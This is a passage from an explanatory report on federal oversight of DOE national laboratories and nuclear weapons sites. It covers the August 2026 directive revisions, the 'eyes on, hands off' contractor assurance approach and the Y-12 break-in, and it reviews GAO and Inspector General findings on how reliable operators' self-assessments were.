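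A proper estimate of the cost of oversight would include staff hours on both sides, the cost of delay and any work that the laboratory abandoned because getting permission was too much trouble. It would exclude the inspections and paperwork that a similar private laboratory would face from insurers, customers and state regulators. The laboratories' counts make none of these adjustments. The laboratories also have an interest in showing that the burden is heavy, as DOE's inspectors do in showing that their visits are useful.

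The benefits are even harder to measure. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rule costs all the sites together $2 million a year and helps prevent an accident that would cost $400 million. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of that accident by half a percentage point, or prevents one accident every 200 years. No one could detect an effect that small in the department's history. The laboratories can therefore truthfully say that they see no benefit from the rule, but its defenders can correctly answer that this doesn't show the rule is ineffective.

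The burden of oversight can be roughly compared with the cost of past failures. DOE's recent financial statements put its liability for cleaning up contaminated sites at more than $500 billion. Most of that comes from weapons production rather than laboratories, and some of the contamination came from practices that were normal at the time, so the figure does not show what better supervision would have saved. Still, it shows that the number of inspections alone is a poor argument for having fewer of them, because that number leaves out the damage inspections may prevent.

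### The directives of August 2026

DOE is now trying to remove many of its accumulated rules. It began in March 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright issued an order on construction and staffing that drew on proposals from all 17 laboratory directors, according to *DOE eases regulation of national laboratories* (Zhang, 2025). An October 2025 memo then set out Project Velocity, a broader review of about 80 orders. *At Nuclear Deterrence Summit, Lab Directors Frame Regulatory Reform* (Wilden, 2026) describes the project as one of DOE's most ambitious deregulation efforts in decades, meant to speed up warhead modernization.

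The first results came out on 13 August 2026 under a new name, the Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative. According to DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), the changes would leave scientists more time for research, keep "rigorous safety and security standards" and act on more than three decades of outside recommendations. The announcement gives no estimate of the hours or money the changes would save.

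Even the number of changed directives is uncertain. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) counts about 58 directives revised or cancelled, 34 of them in the lab's own contract. A letter from two members of Congress, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), counts 46 revised and four cancelled.

Cancelling a directive does not immediately free an operator from it, because under the new orders, requirements already in a contract stay in force until someone changes the contract. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, which lists the directives that bind the particle-physics laboratory near Chicago, shows such a change on 18 August; some of its entries appear below.

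| Subject | Orders | Fermilab's list after 18 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment, safety and health reporting | 231.1B | Removed |
| Reporting of accidents and other "occurrences" | 232.2A | Removed |
| Technical standards program | 252.1A | Removed |
| Differing professional opinions on technical safety issues | 442.2 | Removed |
| Controlled information, physical protection, guard forces and nuclear material accounting | 471.7, 473.1A, 473.2A, 474.2A | Removed as a general security order, 470.7, was added |
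| Independent oversight, quality assurance and facility safety | 227.1B, 414.1F, 420.1D | Present in revised form |
| Accident investigations, employee concerns and integrated safety management | 225.1B, 442.1B, 450.2 | Kept |

The first four orders in the table are probably the four that the letter says were cancelled, since it complains about the loss of occurrence reports, injury reports and a formal way to resolve disputes. The match is an inference from one laboratory's contract.

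The loss of occurrence reporting may matter most. DOE had described the program as a way to notify all its sites promptly of events that could harm people, the environment or national security, and to look for patterns among them. The revised order on operating experience still requires headquarters to draw lessons from occurrence reports and summarize them daily. It assigns this work to the Office of Health, Safety and Security, which DOE broke up in 2014. DOE has therefore kept its system for spreading lessons but, at least at Fermilab, removed the order requiring the reports that supplied much of the system's information.

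Some of this reporting continues. DOE's *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025) created a separate requirement for the sites under that office. Safety laws and regulations still apply, and operators may continue to report events through their own systems. But if each office uses its own definitions, headquarters will find it harder to notice when the same fault appears at several sites.

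### Inspections, operations and construction

The revised orders kept many federal powers. DOE's *Independent Oversight Program* (2026) still requires operators to give inspectors from the Office of Enterprise Assessments access to sites, networks, staff and documents. The inspectors may still run unannounced tests, such as attempts to break into a computer network, but must first consult a few trusted people from the responsible DOE offices. If they find an imminent danger, they must notify the responsible DOE manager in writing within 24 hours.

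The same order forbids them to duplicate any assessment that federal staff or the operator carried out in the previous 12 months or plan for the next 12. On a literal reading, an operator that reviews fire safety every year could therefore prevent them from ever inspecting it. The order also forbids them to duplicate anything "subject to" a contractor assurance system (the operator's own arrangements for finding and correcting problems), yet it requires them to judge whether those systems work.

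An exception may reconcile these instructions. Where assessments overlap, inspectors can still pursue "material concerns" about whether the earlier work was adequate. But they may need to inspect the site themselves to identify such a concern. This restriction is significant given the 2012 break-in at Y-12, where the operator's assurances had proved unreliable. Its effect will depend on how senior officials settle disputes, which can go up to the Deputy Secretary.

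DOE's *Conduct of Operations* (2026) covers the daily running of nuclear facilities. It lists 14 areas in which the operator must set up suitable practices, including shift handovers, alarms and equipment checks. The order usually leaves the method to the operator, but DOE must still assign its own representatives to watch the work. Some detailed rules also remain, such as that labels must be durable and securely attached, and that staff must correct mistakes in a log without hiding the original entry. These small rules matter because a worker who misreads a label or a log at a nuclear facility may open the wrong valve.

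DOE also revised its main nuclear safety orders instead of cancelling them. DOE's *Facility Safety* (2026) still covers fire, natural hazards such as earthquakes, and the prevention of accidental nuclear chain reactions. DOE's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart* (2026) still requires reviews before work begins or resumes at nuclear facilities in the two highest hazard categories.

The clearest transfer of authority is in construction. DOE's *Secretary Wright Acts to Remove Red Tape, Accelerate Mission Execution* reproduces the March 2025 order that raised the limit for delegating projects to laboratory operators from $50 million to $300 million. DOE's *Program and Project Management for the Acquisition of Capital Assets* (2026) makes that limit part of the standing rules and extends it to the weapons plants and other sites. The operator must still give the program office a plan,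 performance targets and progress milestones. An operator with a good record can also, with approval, take charge of low-risk projects above $300 million.

Delegation is optional, so officials can keep control of a project that worries them, but they need to know enough to recognise which projects those are. Zhang reported that in 2025 the leading Democratic appropriators for DOE worried that the change would reduce oversight of major construction projects and could lead to overruns and delays. At their request, GAO (2026) examined how DOE's offices were applying the change to ongoing projects and how it might affect oversight.

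### Who objected

On 20 November 2026, Representative Marcy Kaptur and Senator Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund DOE, asked the department's acting Inspector General to investigate the new wording. They wanted to know whether operators had proposed or drafted it, what safety analysis supported it, and whether the changes would make cost overruns and injuries harder to detect. Their letter, published by the Senate Appropriations Committee, made no findings on these points. DOE had acknowledged working with laboratory leaders, who know which rules waste time but also benefit from looser supervision.

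The DNFSB had raised a different objection before the directives appeared. Its *Annual Directives Letter* (2026), sent in March, noted that DOE was revising important safety rules and writing separate ones for individual programs. Exchange Monitor's *DOE reviewing orders under “Project Velocity” to accelerate nuclear enterprise work* (2026) reported that the board could not tell which standards it would need to review that year, because DOE had changed how it managed and communicated revisions. The board asked for a briefing and urged DOE to keep its established process for expert comment. In July DNFSB (2026) returned to DOE's handling of the board's requests for information. It had told Congress in January that DOE had not formally refused any request but had been slow to answer.

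Objections to losing information are stronger than general objections to deregulation. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a sponsor loses a chance to interfere when it gives up an approval, but giving up a report also makes it less able to judge everything else. DOE could remove many approvals and still supervise well if it kept learning promptly about accidents, injuries and technical disagreements. It has less reason to cut those reports unless it can show that they duplicate information it already receives.

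Tri-Valley CAREs also opposes a proposed DOE rule on "zero-based regulating", under which many regulations would expire automatically unless the department reviewed and renewed them by a deadline. Officials, who usually have an incentive to leave old rules alone, would have to justify keeping them, but a useful protection could expire because an understaffed office missed the deadline. The group wants DOE to exempt rules on nuclear safety, security and the protection of whistleblowers, who are often the first to notice what the operator has not reported.

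## How was "eyes on, hands off" oversight meant to work?

Adding rules after each accident gave federal staff more to check every year. In 2002 DOE began trying a different approach: operators would look for their own mistakes, and federal staff would check how well they did so. An internal memo that April proposed this for the Office of Science, along with more use of national standards and outside certification. In December the NNSA announced a similar plan for lower-risk activities such as business operations. In 2005 DOE issued Policy 226.1 and an order that required operators to set up contractor assurance systems, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2015).

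The reform moved federal staff from transactional oversight, such as visiting a workshop to see whether it is safe, towards systems-based oversight, such as reading the operator's accident reports and checking whether managers acted on them. The same number of federal staff can oversee more work this way, but only if the operator records its problems honestly.

### The Kansas City trial

By April 2006 the head of the NNSA thought the reforms were moving too slowly and chose the Kansas City Plant in Missouri to try them out. A Honeywell subsidiary operates the plant, which makes electronic and other non-nuclear parts for nuclear weapons. The changes took effect in 2007.

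The operator counted 160 requirements from DOE orders, regulations and other standards before the trial and 71 site requirements by 2009, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2014). The plant still had to follow federal laws, but ISO 9001, an international standard for managing quality, replaced DOE's own quality rules. The plant also closed its fire department and relied on the city's, which it said saved more than $465,000 over two years. A joint board of federal and operator staff began screening new directives and rejected 235 of 370, some because they did not suit a non-nuclear site and others because the plant's own standards already covered the subject.

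For lower-risk work, federal staff stopped checking compliance directly and instead monitored the operator's systems. They also relied more on outside reviewers, including Honeywell itself and the foundation that runs Missouri's state quality award. The site office could now decide which findings from outside audits the operator had to address, though an official told GAO that it had never rejected a finding. This power could protect the plant from irrelevant demands, but it also let the office dismiss unfavorable findings about a site it was responsible for.

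The best-known result of the trial is a saving of nearly $14 million in fiscal year 2007, about 3 per cent of the plant's $434 million budget. A consulting firm, J.W. Bibler & Associates, calculated the figure in January 2008. GAO writes in one place that the operator commissioned the study and in another that the site office did. Both had helped to design the reforms, so either one had a stake in the result.

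The figure includes savings that the reforms produced only "indirectly", and the plant was modernising its operations at the same time, so the effect of lighter oversight is hard to isolate. A study of the first year also could not include the cost of any problems that appeared later. Nobody had repeated the calculation by 2014.

Only $936,000 of the total savings came from the site office, which did not replace eight staff who left. DOE's safety and security inspectors reported in March 2008 that the office had missed a significant share of its planned security reviews in fiscal year 2007 because it was short of staff. Part of the savings may therefore have come from not doing planned oversight. The inspectors still thought the new approach could provide enough oversight at a lower cost.

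### Was a factory a fair test?

Kansas City differed from the other weapons sites in ways that made the reforms easier and safer to try. The table uses GAO's 2014 figures. Category I nuclear material needs the most protection and Category IV the least.

| Site | Owners of the operator | Nuclear facilities | Nuclear material | High explosives work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City Plant | One company | 0 | Category IV | No |
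| Sandia | One company | 5 | Category III | Yes |
| Lawrence Livermore | Four companies, two universities | 8 | Category III | Yes |
| Los Alamos | Three companies, one university | 13 | Category I | Yes |
| Y-12 | Four companies | 33 | Category I | No |

The trial was a reasonable test of whether DOE's rules duplicated commercial ones, but a poor test of whether an operator would catch the early signs of a nuclear accident. Inspections and delivery dates give an electronics factory frequent evidence about its performance, whereas a plutonium building can go for years without an accident while its safety equipment deteriorates.

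The relationship was also unusual because Honeywell and its predecessors had run the plant since 1949. Honeywell could extend its existing management systems to the site, whereas a partnership of several companies has no single set of systems to extend. In its own April 2008 review, the site office said it was unclear how similar reforms would apply at sites with nuclear work.

The NNSA partly accepted this. In February 2010 it asked Sandia and the Nevada Test Site to try similar reforms for their non-nuclear activities only. This was a better test because both sites do low-risk work alongside dangerous work. But the NNSA asked them to identify savings, which measure the benefit of lighter oversight and not its risk. The NNSA also considered replacing DOE directives with industry standards at all its sites but, according to GAO, judged the idea unsuitable for nuclear and other high-hazard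 work.

### The 2008 directive

NNSA (2008), a directive dated 17 October, set out the agency-wide version. Its central rule was that a site office could rely on an operator's assurance system only as far as the office's own documented evaluations justified. To make those evaluations, federal staff could accompany the operator's inspectors, compare the operator's findings with an outside review of the same area, or check whether the operator had resolved earlier problems. The operator had to give federal staff electronic access to the information in its assurance system.

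The amount of direct checking depended on the subject. For ordinary environmental, safety and health matters, site offices were to rely mainly on the assurance system. For nuclear safety, they had to observe work or examine specific work products. The directive required federal staff to assess the most important class of safety equipment at least every three years and the next class at least every five, although they could assess a sample of similar systems. For security, each site office had to evaluate the operator's whole program every year and confirm that the operator had carried out its corrective plans.

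These requirements were demanding for a policy that critics later described as leaving operators alone. They also took staff time, because an office had to show that an operator deserved trust before it could save effort by relying on that trust.

### The six-month pause and NAP-21

The NNSA later gave the operators of its eight sites a six-month break from many scheduled oversight reviews. Digital Podcast, summarising a critical discussion of the decision, compared it to supervising a child less after the child had accidentally blown apart a building. A pause could give operators time to build their assurance systems, and it need not be dangerous if site offices kept up the required nuclear and security checks. But it fits badly with the 2008 directive, under which an operator earned lighter checking through evidence about its own site, because the pause covered all eight sites at once.

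DOE also reduced its safety directives from 80 to 42 through an initiative that began in March 2010. The NNSA replaced DOE's requirements for physical protection and classified information with two shorter policies of its own.

NNSA's *NAP-21, Transformational Governance and Oversight*, issued on 28 February 2011, was the fullest statement of the new approach. It extended ideas from Kansas City to every NNSA site, and the agency hoped to need fewer federal staff as a result. NAP-21 also introduced "affirmation" reviews, in which a team from NNSA's program and site offices would visit a site to confirm that the operator's system was reliable and that the site office's mix of checks was appropriate.

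The NNSA issued NAP-21 with one chapter blank except for a note promising the details later, and it never wrote the chapter. Officials told GAO that the chapter would have explained how to identify which requirements were essential and which an industry standard could replace. Kansas City had started with that step. The NNSA told the other sites to rely more on assurance systems but gave them no method for simplifying the rules those systems had to cover.

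It was also unclear whether the systems should cover a laboratory's main work. DOE's policies applied them to supporting functions such as safety, security and emergency planning, but NAP-21 also referred to meeting "mission objectives", which would include maintaining the weapons stockpile. When GAO surveyed the seven site offices, five said their operators' systems covered such work fully and two said partly.

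The more serious difficulty was that, under NAP-21, the NNSA also planned to use the information in the yearly ratings that helped to determine fees worth hundreds of millions of dollars. By Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, a promise to keep "hands off" ordinary problems could make the operator more willing to let the sponsor see them. But an operator that recorded its faults candidly might keep its freedom and still lose money.

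The NNSA replaced the 2008 directive and NAP-21 in August 2016. The new directive (NNSA, 2016) still based the depth of federal oversight on the risk of the work and the strength of the operator's systems. It gave more weight to the operator's parent companies, where the contract allowed, and had teams of federal and operator staff review each site's arrangements.

### What an assurance system must contain

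DOE's *Implementation of Department of Energy Oversight Policy* (2011), known as Order 226.1B, applied across the department, including the science laboratories. It requires an assurance system to have six elements:

1. A method for checking that the assurance system itself works. Outside audits and peer reviews can add to the operator's own checks but cannot replace them.
2. Rigorous and credible self-assessments that reflect risk and cover activities where a failure could have severe consequences.
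3. A documented system for recording problems, ranking them and correcting them on time. For serious problems, the operator must find the cause, fix it and later check that the fix prevented a recurrence.
4. Timely communication with the contracting officer, including electronic access to the information.
5. Continuous feedback and improvement, through such means as staff hotlines, union comments and lessons from earlier work.
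6. Measures and targets for performance, including comparisons with other DOE operators, industry and research institutions.

NAP-21's own list of five attributes overlaps with this one but has no separate entry for reporting to the contracting officer or for testing the assurance system. The affirmation reviews were meant to provide some of that testing from outside.

The other elements depend on the third, because self-assessments and hotlines achieve little unless someone ranks and fixes the problems they reveal. Ranking also gives the operator considerable discretion. If the operator classes a fault as minor, the requirement to find the cause no longer applies, and federal staff who look only at serious problems will not see the fault.

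Order 226.1B also required DOE to keep enough technical ability and knowledge of each site to make informed decisions and evaluate the operator. Systems-based oversight reduces the number of inspections, but it may need inspectors with more expertise. Judging whether an operator's analysis has found the real cause of a fire is harder than checking whether a fire door closes.

The six elements still apply. But GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) found that neither DOE nor its environmental clean-up office had defined what makes an assurance system "effective", so an operator can have all six without anyone agreeing on whether they work. In August 2025 the Office of Nuclear Energy issued its own version of the order, which still prioritizes oversight of high-hazard nuclear work (DOE, 2025).

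### Three factors for deciding how much to check

NAP-21 told site offices to weigh three factors when choosing between transactional and systems-based oversight of an activity:

- **Risk:** how likely it was that something would go wrong and harm people, the environment or the program's goals.
- **Past performance:** how well the operator had carried out that particular activity before.
- **Maturity of the assurance system:** how far federal staff could trust the operator's information and its ability to find and fix weaknesses.

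The Nevada site office, for example, scored each activity for its risks to safety, security, the mission and cost, then considered the operator's record and the maturity of its system. The combined score helped set the year's schedule of federal inspections and operator self-assessments. A low-risk activity with a good record, such as routine purchasing, could lose most of its direct inspections. A poor record or an untested system would justify keeping them.

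The three factors did not carry equal weight, because the government was supposed to keep checking nuclear safety and security directly however good the operator's record or system was. The 2008 directive had already classed nuclear safety, the protection of nuclear material and cybersecurity as high-risk, and it stated that nuclear safety oversight should "preclude, not just minimize" the possibility of a catastrophic accident.

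The exception exists partly because an accident could be severe and partly because past performance is weak evidence about rare events. For illustration, suppose a badly run facility has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year. Its chance of going ten years without one is about 82 per cent (0.98¹⁰), so ten accident-free years do little to distinguish it from a safe facility. Payroll errors, by contrast, happen often enough for a year's record to be informative.

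The maturity of the assurance system has a similar weakness. Federal staff can see how the system handles frequent, minor faults, but they may have no example of it handling a severe one. Direct inspection can reveal a disabled alarm or a corroded pipe before it contributes to an accident.

Federal staff can also count the same evidence twice when weighing the factors. If they judge past performance by the operator's self-assessments, an operator that overlooks its faults will appear to have both a good record and a reliable system. NAP-21 gave no detailed instructions for judging either, so each site office had to avoid this mistake on its own.

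### One broken camera, two kinds of oversight

Suppose a security camera on a laboratory's fence stops working. Under transactional oversight, a federal inspector finds the fault during a walkthrough or a yearly security survey and records a violation. The operator writes a plan to correct it, which the site office approves. A technician repairs the camera, and a federal official checks the picture before closing the case.

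This process gives good evidence that someone fixed that camera, but inspectors may take a long time to find the fault. If they test a random tenth of the cameras each month, a broken one has a 28 per cent chance of going a year without a test. The operator's own guards would probably notice sooner, but an operator used to waiting for inspectors may not treat the repair as urgent. The operator may also fix only the camera in the report, without asking why it failed.

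Under systems-based oversight, the guard who sees the blank screen reports it that day. The operator's staff enter the fault in a database, rank it and post someone at the fence until the camera works. If they rank the fault as serious, they must also look for the cause. They may find that rain has entered a type of connector that 40 other cameras share, and replace all the connectors. A few months later they check that the new ones have stayed dry. Federal staff, who may never visit the camera, look at how many serious faults remain open and how long repairs take. They also test a sample of the cameras recorded as repaired to see whether the database is accurate.

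Here the failures come from people and records. If screens often go blank, guards may stop reporting them. Someone may rank the fault too low, or treat the temporary guard as a solution and delay the repair for months. A chart of how quickly staff record faults can look excellent while the list of unrepaired cameras grows.

Federal staff may also see the growing list and do nothing. GAO reported that before the 2012 break-in at Y-12, officials there believed they could not make the operator complete repairs as long as it had identified the broken equipment and taken temporary measures, such as sending a guard. Systems-based oversight needs a point at which federal staff step in, such as a time limit on temporary measures. Federal staff also need to choose some cameras and check them directly, because a database won't include faults that nobody entered.

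### Where the phrase came from

It is unclear who coined "eyes on, hands off". Neither the 2008 directive nor Order 226.1B uses the phrase. Don Cook, who ran the NNSA's weapons programs, was an early supporter. ExchangeMonitor (2014) quotes him as saying "eyes-on, hands-off oversight has been my aspiration for several years". The page is dated 2014, but Cook was discussing the House's defence bill for fiscal year 2013, so he probably spoke in 2012.

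Cook wanted a partnership in which the government would keep watching the laboratories and plants but interfere less in how operators ran them. He argued that safety and security had improved over the previous three to six years, and that current problems were much smaller than those of 20 years earlier. Past performance is more convincing evidence about everyday accidents than about rare and serious failures.

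Critics attacked the idea before the phrase became well known. In early 2007, Brian, speaking for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, complained to a House subcommittee that a new NNSA pilot program had handed oversight to the contractor itself (*Continuing Security Concerns at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*).

At a House subcommittee hearing on 28 February 2013, lawmakers blamed the "eyes on, hands off" policy for the Y-12 break-in, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Brigadier General Sandra Finan, who commanded the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, told the subcommittee that under this policy NNSA staff were "not really to interact with the contractor in executing security duties".

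Supporters and critics used "eyes on, hands off" to describe different things. Cook meant that officials should interfere less, while Finan described staff who thought they should not intervene at all. The written rules were closer to Cook's meaning, because they still required officials to act on known problems. The 2008 directive required site offices to resolve nuclear safety problems effectively and to confirm that operators had corrected security weaknesses. Order 226.1B required federal managers to ensure that problems were corrected on time.

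## What happened when self-assurance was tested?

Federal officials at Y-12, the Tennessee plant that processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons, understood "hands off" much as Finan described. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012, and NNSA officials considered it one of the best performers in the weapons complex.

### The Y-12 break-in

Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences at the Y-12 plant and reached the building that holds its highly enriched uranium. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reconstructed the break-in from interviews and records.

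Alarms went off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer inside the building checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules allowed only if the camera was locked in position. The camera showed the activists breaking through the barriers, but the officer missed them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. The activists defaced the building and beat on its wall with a hammer, and guards took them for maintenance workers. The first officer to arrive stayed in his car to answer a supervisor's call, and noticed the activists only when they walked up to surrender. He did not draw his weapon, and he let them wander and take things out of their backpacks.

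A fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been out of service for about six months. Another security feature, which the inquiry does not identify, was broken. One officer said it would have revealed the activists before they cut the innermost fence. Staff had tested the equipment only to see whether it sent a signal, so nobody knew how long it had been broken.

Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant" instead of "critical", which allowed repairs to wait. Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, classed its cameras as critical, and DOE required work on critical repairs to start within 24 hours. Y-12 reclassified its cameras within a day of the break-in.

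The operator and federal officials received a daily report listing all the degraded equipment, but neither worked out how the combined faults affected the security of any one area. When asked why they had let the backlog grow, federal officials said that under the assurance system they "could no longer intervene" once temporary measures were in place. One official had been told to evaluate only whether the operator accomplished the mission, not "how" it worked. This distinction between "what" and "how" was meant to keep officials from managing research, but it had become a reason not to ask for a camera repair.

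Since at least 2010, the site office's quarterly reports to headquarters had described the plant's physical security as performing well. The site office based these reports on the operator's self-assessments, and headquarters based its own high ratings on the reports. All three favourable judgements therefore rested largely on information from the operator. An NNSA task force later concluded that the agency relied "overwhelmingly upon Federal staff simply reviewing contractor-provided data", according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration Contractor Governance* (2013).

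The NNSA had also tested the assurance system. In June 2011 one of its affirmation teams rated the system as fully meeting expectations. GAO reported that the team gave the top rating to every element of federal oversight and to four of the system's five parts. The NNSA reviewed three sites, and all three passed. It later decided that these reviews had focused on whether a system existed and covered the required topics, and had paid too little attention to whether the system worked. After the break-in the NNSA stopped the reviews, and it never finished the project meant to follow them.

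Some causes had little to do with the style of oversight. One company ran the plant and its security equipment, and another supplied the guards under a separate NNSA contract. The guard company had cut patrols after the NNSA told the plant to plan for a smaller security budget. Broken equipment accumulated while maintenance workers were busy installing an $85 million security upgrade. Direct inspection had not revealed the danger either. In May 2012 DOE's independent inspectors found that the plant's systems were highly likely to detect intruders, but they had examined only the alarms. During the intrusion the alarms worked, but the people and cameras that should have responded to them failed to do so.

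### The leaked guard test

A month after the break-in, the same inspectors returned to examine the plant's whole security organisation. On the night of 29 August, one of them found a copy of a written test, with the answers, in a guard supervisor's patrol car. Guards were due to take the test the next day.

The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials at the Y-12* (2012) traced how a draft security test reached the plant's guards. The inspectors preparing the test had sent the draft by encrypted email to "trusted agents", people allowed to see test materials in advance, and asked them to check its accuracy. One of them, a manager at the plant's operator, forwarded it to the guard company. An officer there returned comments, then emailed the questions to shift captains as a study aid, and copies spread to the guards.

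Everyone involved denied any intent to cheat. The Inspector General had no direct evidence against them but doubted their account, partly because the document was clearly marked as a test. The officer's email had also warned that a guard should not have the questions "in hand during an audit". That phrase was missing from one copy of the email in the guard company's formal response, and the Inspector General could not establish whether the omission was a mistake or a cover-up. The company dismissed the officer who sent the email.

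The inspectors had also sent the draft to a federal security official at Y-12, who said it was not his role to comment. Friedman (2013) added in *Nuclear Security*, his testimony to Congress as Inspector General, that the official claimed to know too little about local security procedures to comment. The inspectors said that this was common at other sites and that, because of "eyes on, hands off", they had to show tests to the contractors they were testing.

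The NNSA denied that its oversight policy had contributed to the leak of the test, and blamed the operator's manager for abusing his position as a trusted agent. His conduct explains how the leak happened, but the inspectors needed his help because they could not rely on a federal official to check the questions. That weakness matters more for oversight than the manager's conduct, because an official who cannot check a test of the guards would also struggle to judge the operator's own assessment of them.

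### Sandia's self-assessments

Sandia, one of the three weapons laboratories, provides the clearest evidence from a research site. Its line managers had to assess how well their own groups followed the laboratory's safety system. They completed 240 of these assessments after 2006 and identified a problem significant enough to need a formal corrective action plan in only three. Outside reviewers had found numerous significant weaknesses in the same area since 2005, many of them repeatedly.

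Outsiders kept finding the same kinds of problem, while the managers' assessments seldom did. This is stronger evidence than the low number alone, because most assessments could honestly have found nothing serious if each covered one small group. The Inspector General's 2013 audit also gives no count of the outside findings, so the two rates cannot be compared.

A laboratory's self-assessments can fail without anyone concealing problems. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that Sandia had not given managers the tools or training to assess themselves properly, and that the federal site office had no specific measures for rating how managers carried out important safety controls. The NNSA's affirmation team detected the weakness in March 2012, when it rated Sandia's assurance system as only partially meeting expectations and called its assessments inconsistent. A headquarters official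 still described the systems at Sandia and Y-12 as "highly performing".

The audit's results for other sites were mixed. Los Alamos had not developed its system far enough for the NNSA to affirm it. Auditors found no material problems at the Nevada National Security Site, the former nuclear test site.

### What the field offices told GAO

Y-12 and Sandia could have been exceptions. For its 2015 report, GAO surveyed all seven NNSA field offices, which together oversaw eight sites. It tested a web questionnaire with the Livermore and Los Alamos offices, then ran the survey from 24 March to 2 April 2014, and every office replied. At each office, the official mainly responsible for the assurance system could consult colleagues but had to submit a single official answer.

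The table shows how many of the seven offices gave each answer. "Mature" covers the top two of four levels, where the system at least helped managers make decisions. Offices not counted in the last two columns reported an equal mix or did not know.

| Activity | High risk | Mature assurance system | Mainly systems-based oversight | Mainly transactional oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business operations | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
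| Infrastructure | 2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Emergency management | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Mission work, such as maintaining warheads | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Environment, safety and health | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Safeguards and security | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Construction projects | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Some of these choices fit the policy well. Every office relied mainly on the operator's system for business operations, which none considered high-risk. The choices for construction fit the policy badly. None of the seven offices considered construction low-risk, yet three relied mainly on the operator's system. Only one office surveyed rated that system as mature, so at least two of the three had not.

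Less than two years after the Y-12 break-in, three offices told GAO that they still relied mainly on operators' systems for security. GAO asked about security as a whole, which includes lower-risk work, so the answers do not prove that the offices broke the rules. The offices were describing their own supervision, and GAO did not judge whether each choice was right.

Five offices said they had complete procedures for judging an assurance system's maturity, but two had only general descriptions with no rating scale, and the other three used different scales. One of the remaining offices let the operator judge the maturity of its own system. Headquarters could not easily correct for this. A senior official in the weapons program did not know whether the data he used came from operators or federal staff, or whether anyone had checked it. Officials in three headquarters offices said that operators'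 self-assessments tended to understate problems and overstate achievements.

Staff cuts help explain why offices relied on these systems anyway. NNSA federal staff, excluding naval reactors and secure transport, fell from 1,972 in fiscal year 2010 to 1,587 in 2014, a drop of almost 20 per cent. Six of the seven offices said that fewer staff made the new approach difficult, and five lacked particular experts. Only two said that greater reliance on assurance systems had helped make the cuts possible. The others cited causes such as budgets, hiring freezes and departures.

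In planning papers from about 2013, all seven offices said they would cope with having fewer staff by relying more on operators' information. Four said they would consider the risk of the work before reducing oversight. None mentioned the maturity of the assurance system or the operator's record, the other two factors they were supposed to weigh under NAP-21. A shortage of engineers is not evidence that an operator deserves more trust, though it may leave an office with no better choice. The NNSA began a review of staffing needs but abandoned it.

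### The missing definition of "effective"

GAO recommended in 2015 that the NNSA explain how to judge an assurance system. More than six years later, the recommendation was still open, according to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Review of DOE Safety Oversight Effectiveness* (2022). The board's staff examined federal offices at headquarters and several sites and found that DOE relied on assurance systems without enough documented federal evidence that the systems worked.

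The report distinguishes compliance, which requires an operator to have a process for ranking and correcting problems, from the effectiveness of that process. DOE could measure effectiveness by tracking how long serious problems stay open and how often supposedly corrected ones return. At Los Alamos, the clean-up office's procedures had no criteria for judging effectiveness. The NNSA field office's procedures listed points to consider, but its managers were not carrying out the evaluations those procedures required. A field office elsewhere had a systematic method, so evaluating effectiveness was feasible. The staff did not examine the operators' systems directly, so they criticized DOE's grounds for trusting the systems but did not determine how well the systems worked.

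The Department of Energy (DOE) replied that its oversight was adequate but that it would develop criteria using tools from the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), an association of DOE contractors. The board's staff thought these tools useful but noted that they set no threshold for calling a system effective. In January 2026, headquarters officials in DOE's environmental clean-up office told GAO that they knew of no concrete steps to develop the criteria.

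### Nearly 4,000 safety issues

The best evidence about the systems themselves comes from the DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Independent Assessment of U.S. Department of Energy Contractors' Management of Safety Issues* (2024). Between fiscal years 2019 and 2023, the office's specialists visited nine operators of high-hazard nuclear facilities and reviewed how they had handled a sample of 3,898 safety issues. The operators had managed about three in four adequately.

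The quarter they handled badly tended to include the more complex problems and near misses. At one site a falling object nearly killed someone, but the operator ranked the event lower than its own procedures required, so it used a less thorough method to look for the cause. Two more near-fatal incidents with falling objects followed within three months, before staff had finished the analysis, and the operator also ranked those too low.

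Four operators had labelled hundreds of failures to meet requirements as optional improvements, lessons or suggestions, and in many cases acted late or not at all. Eight of the nine operators had determined the causes of only 1 to 23 per cent of the issues reviewed. At two sites, fire protection problems had gone unresolved for more than ten years.

The operators had found roughly 80 per cent or more of their recorded issues themselves, so they were not simply hiding faults. Their systems still missed a good deal, partly because ordinary workers had trouble using them. At one site, staff needed several days of training before they could enter a problem. Each operator recorded between 1,000 and 2,100 issues a year, whereas a commercial nuclear power station with 600 to 1,000 staff typically records about 12,000. The gap suggests that DOE's operators have much less information from which to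 spot a pattern early. It does not show that DOE sites are safer, because power stations count even small corrections to written instructions.

Federal staff were partly to blame, because nearly all the responsible DOE offices had approved operator programs that fell short of DOE's quality rules. The rules required operators to identify the causes of problems, but eight operators had written programs that did this only for more serious issues. The DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments thought vague wording in DOE's directives explained some of the confusion. All nine sites later took corrective action.

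### Three clean-up contracts in 2026

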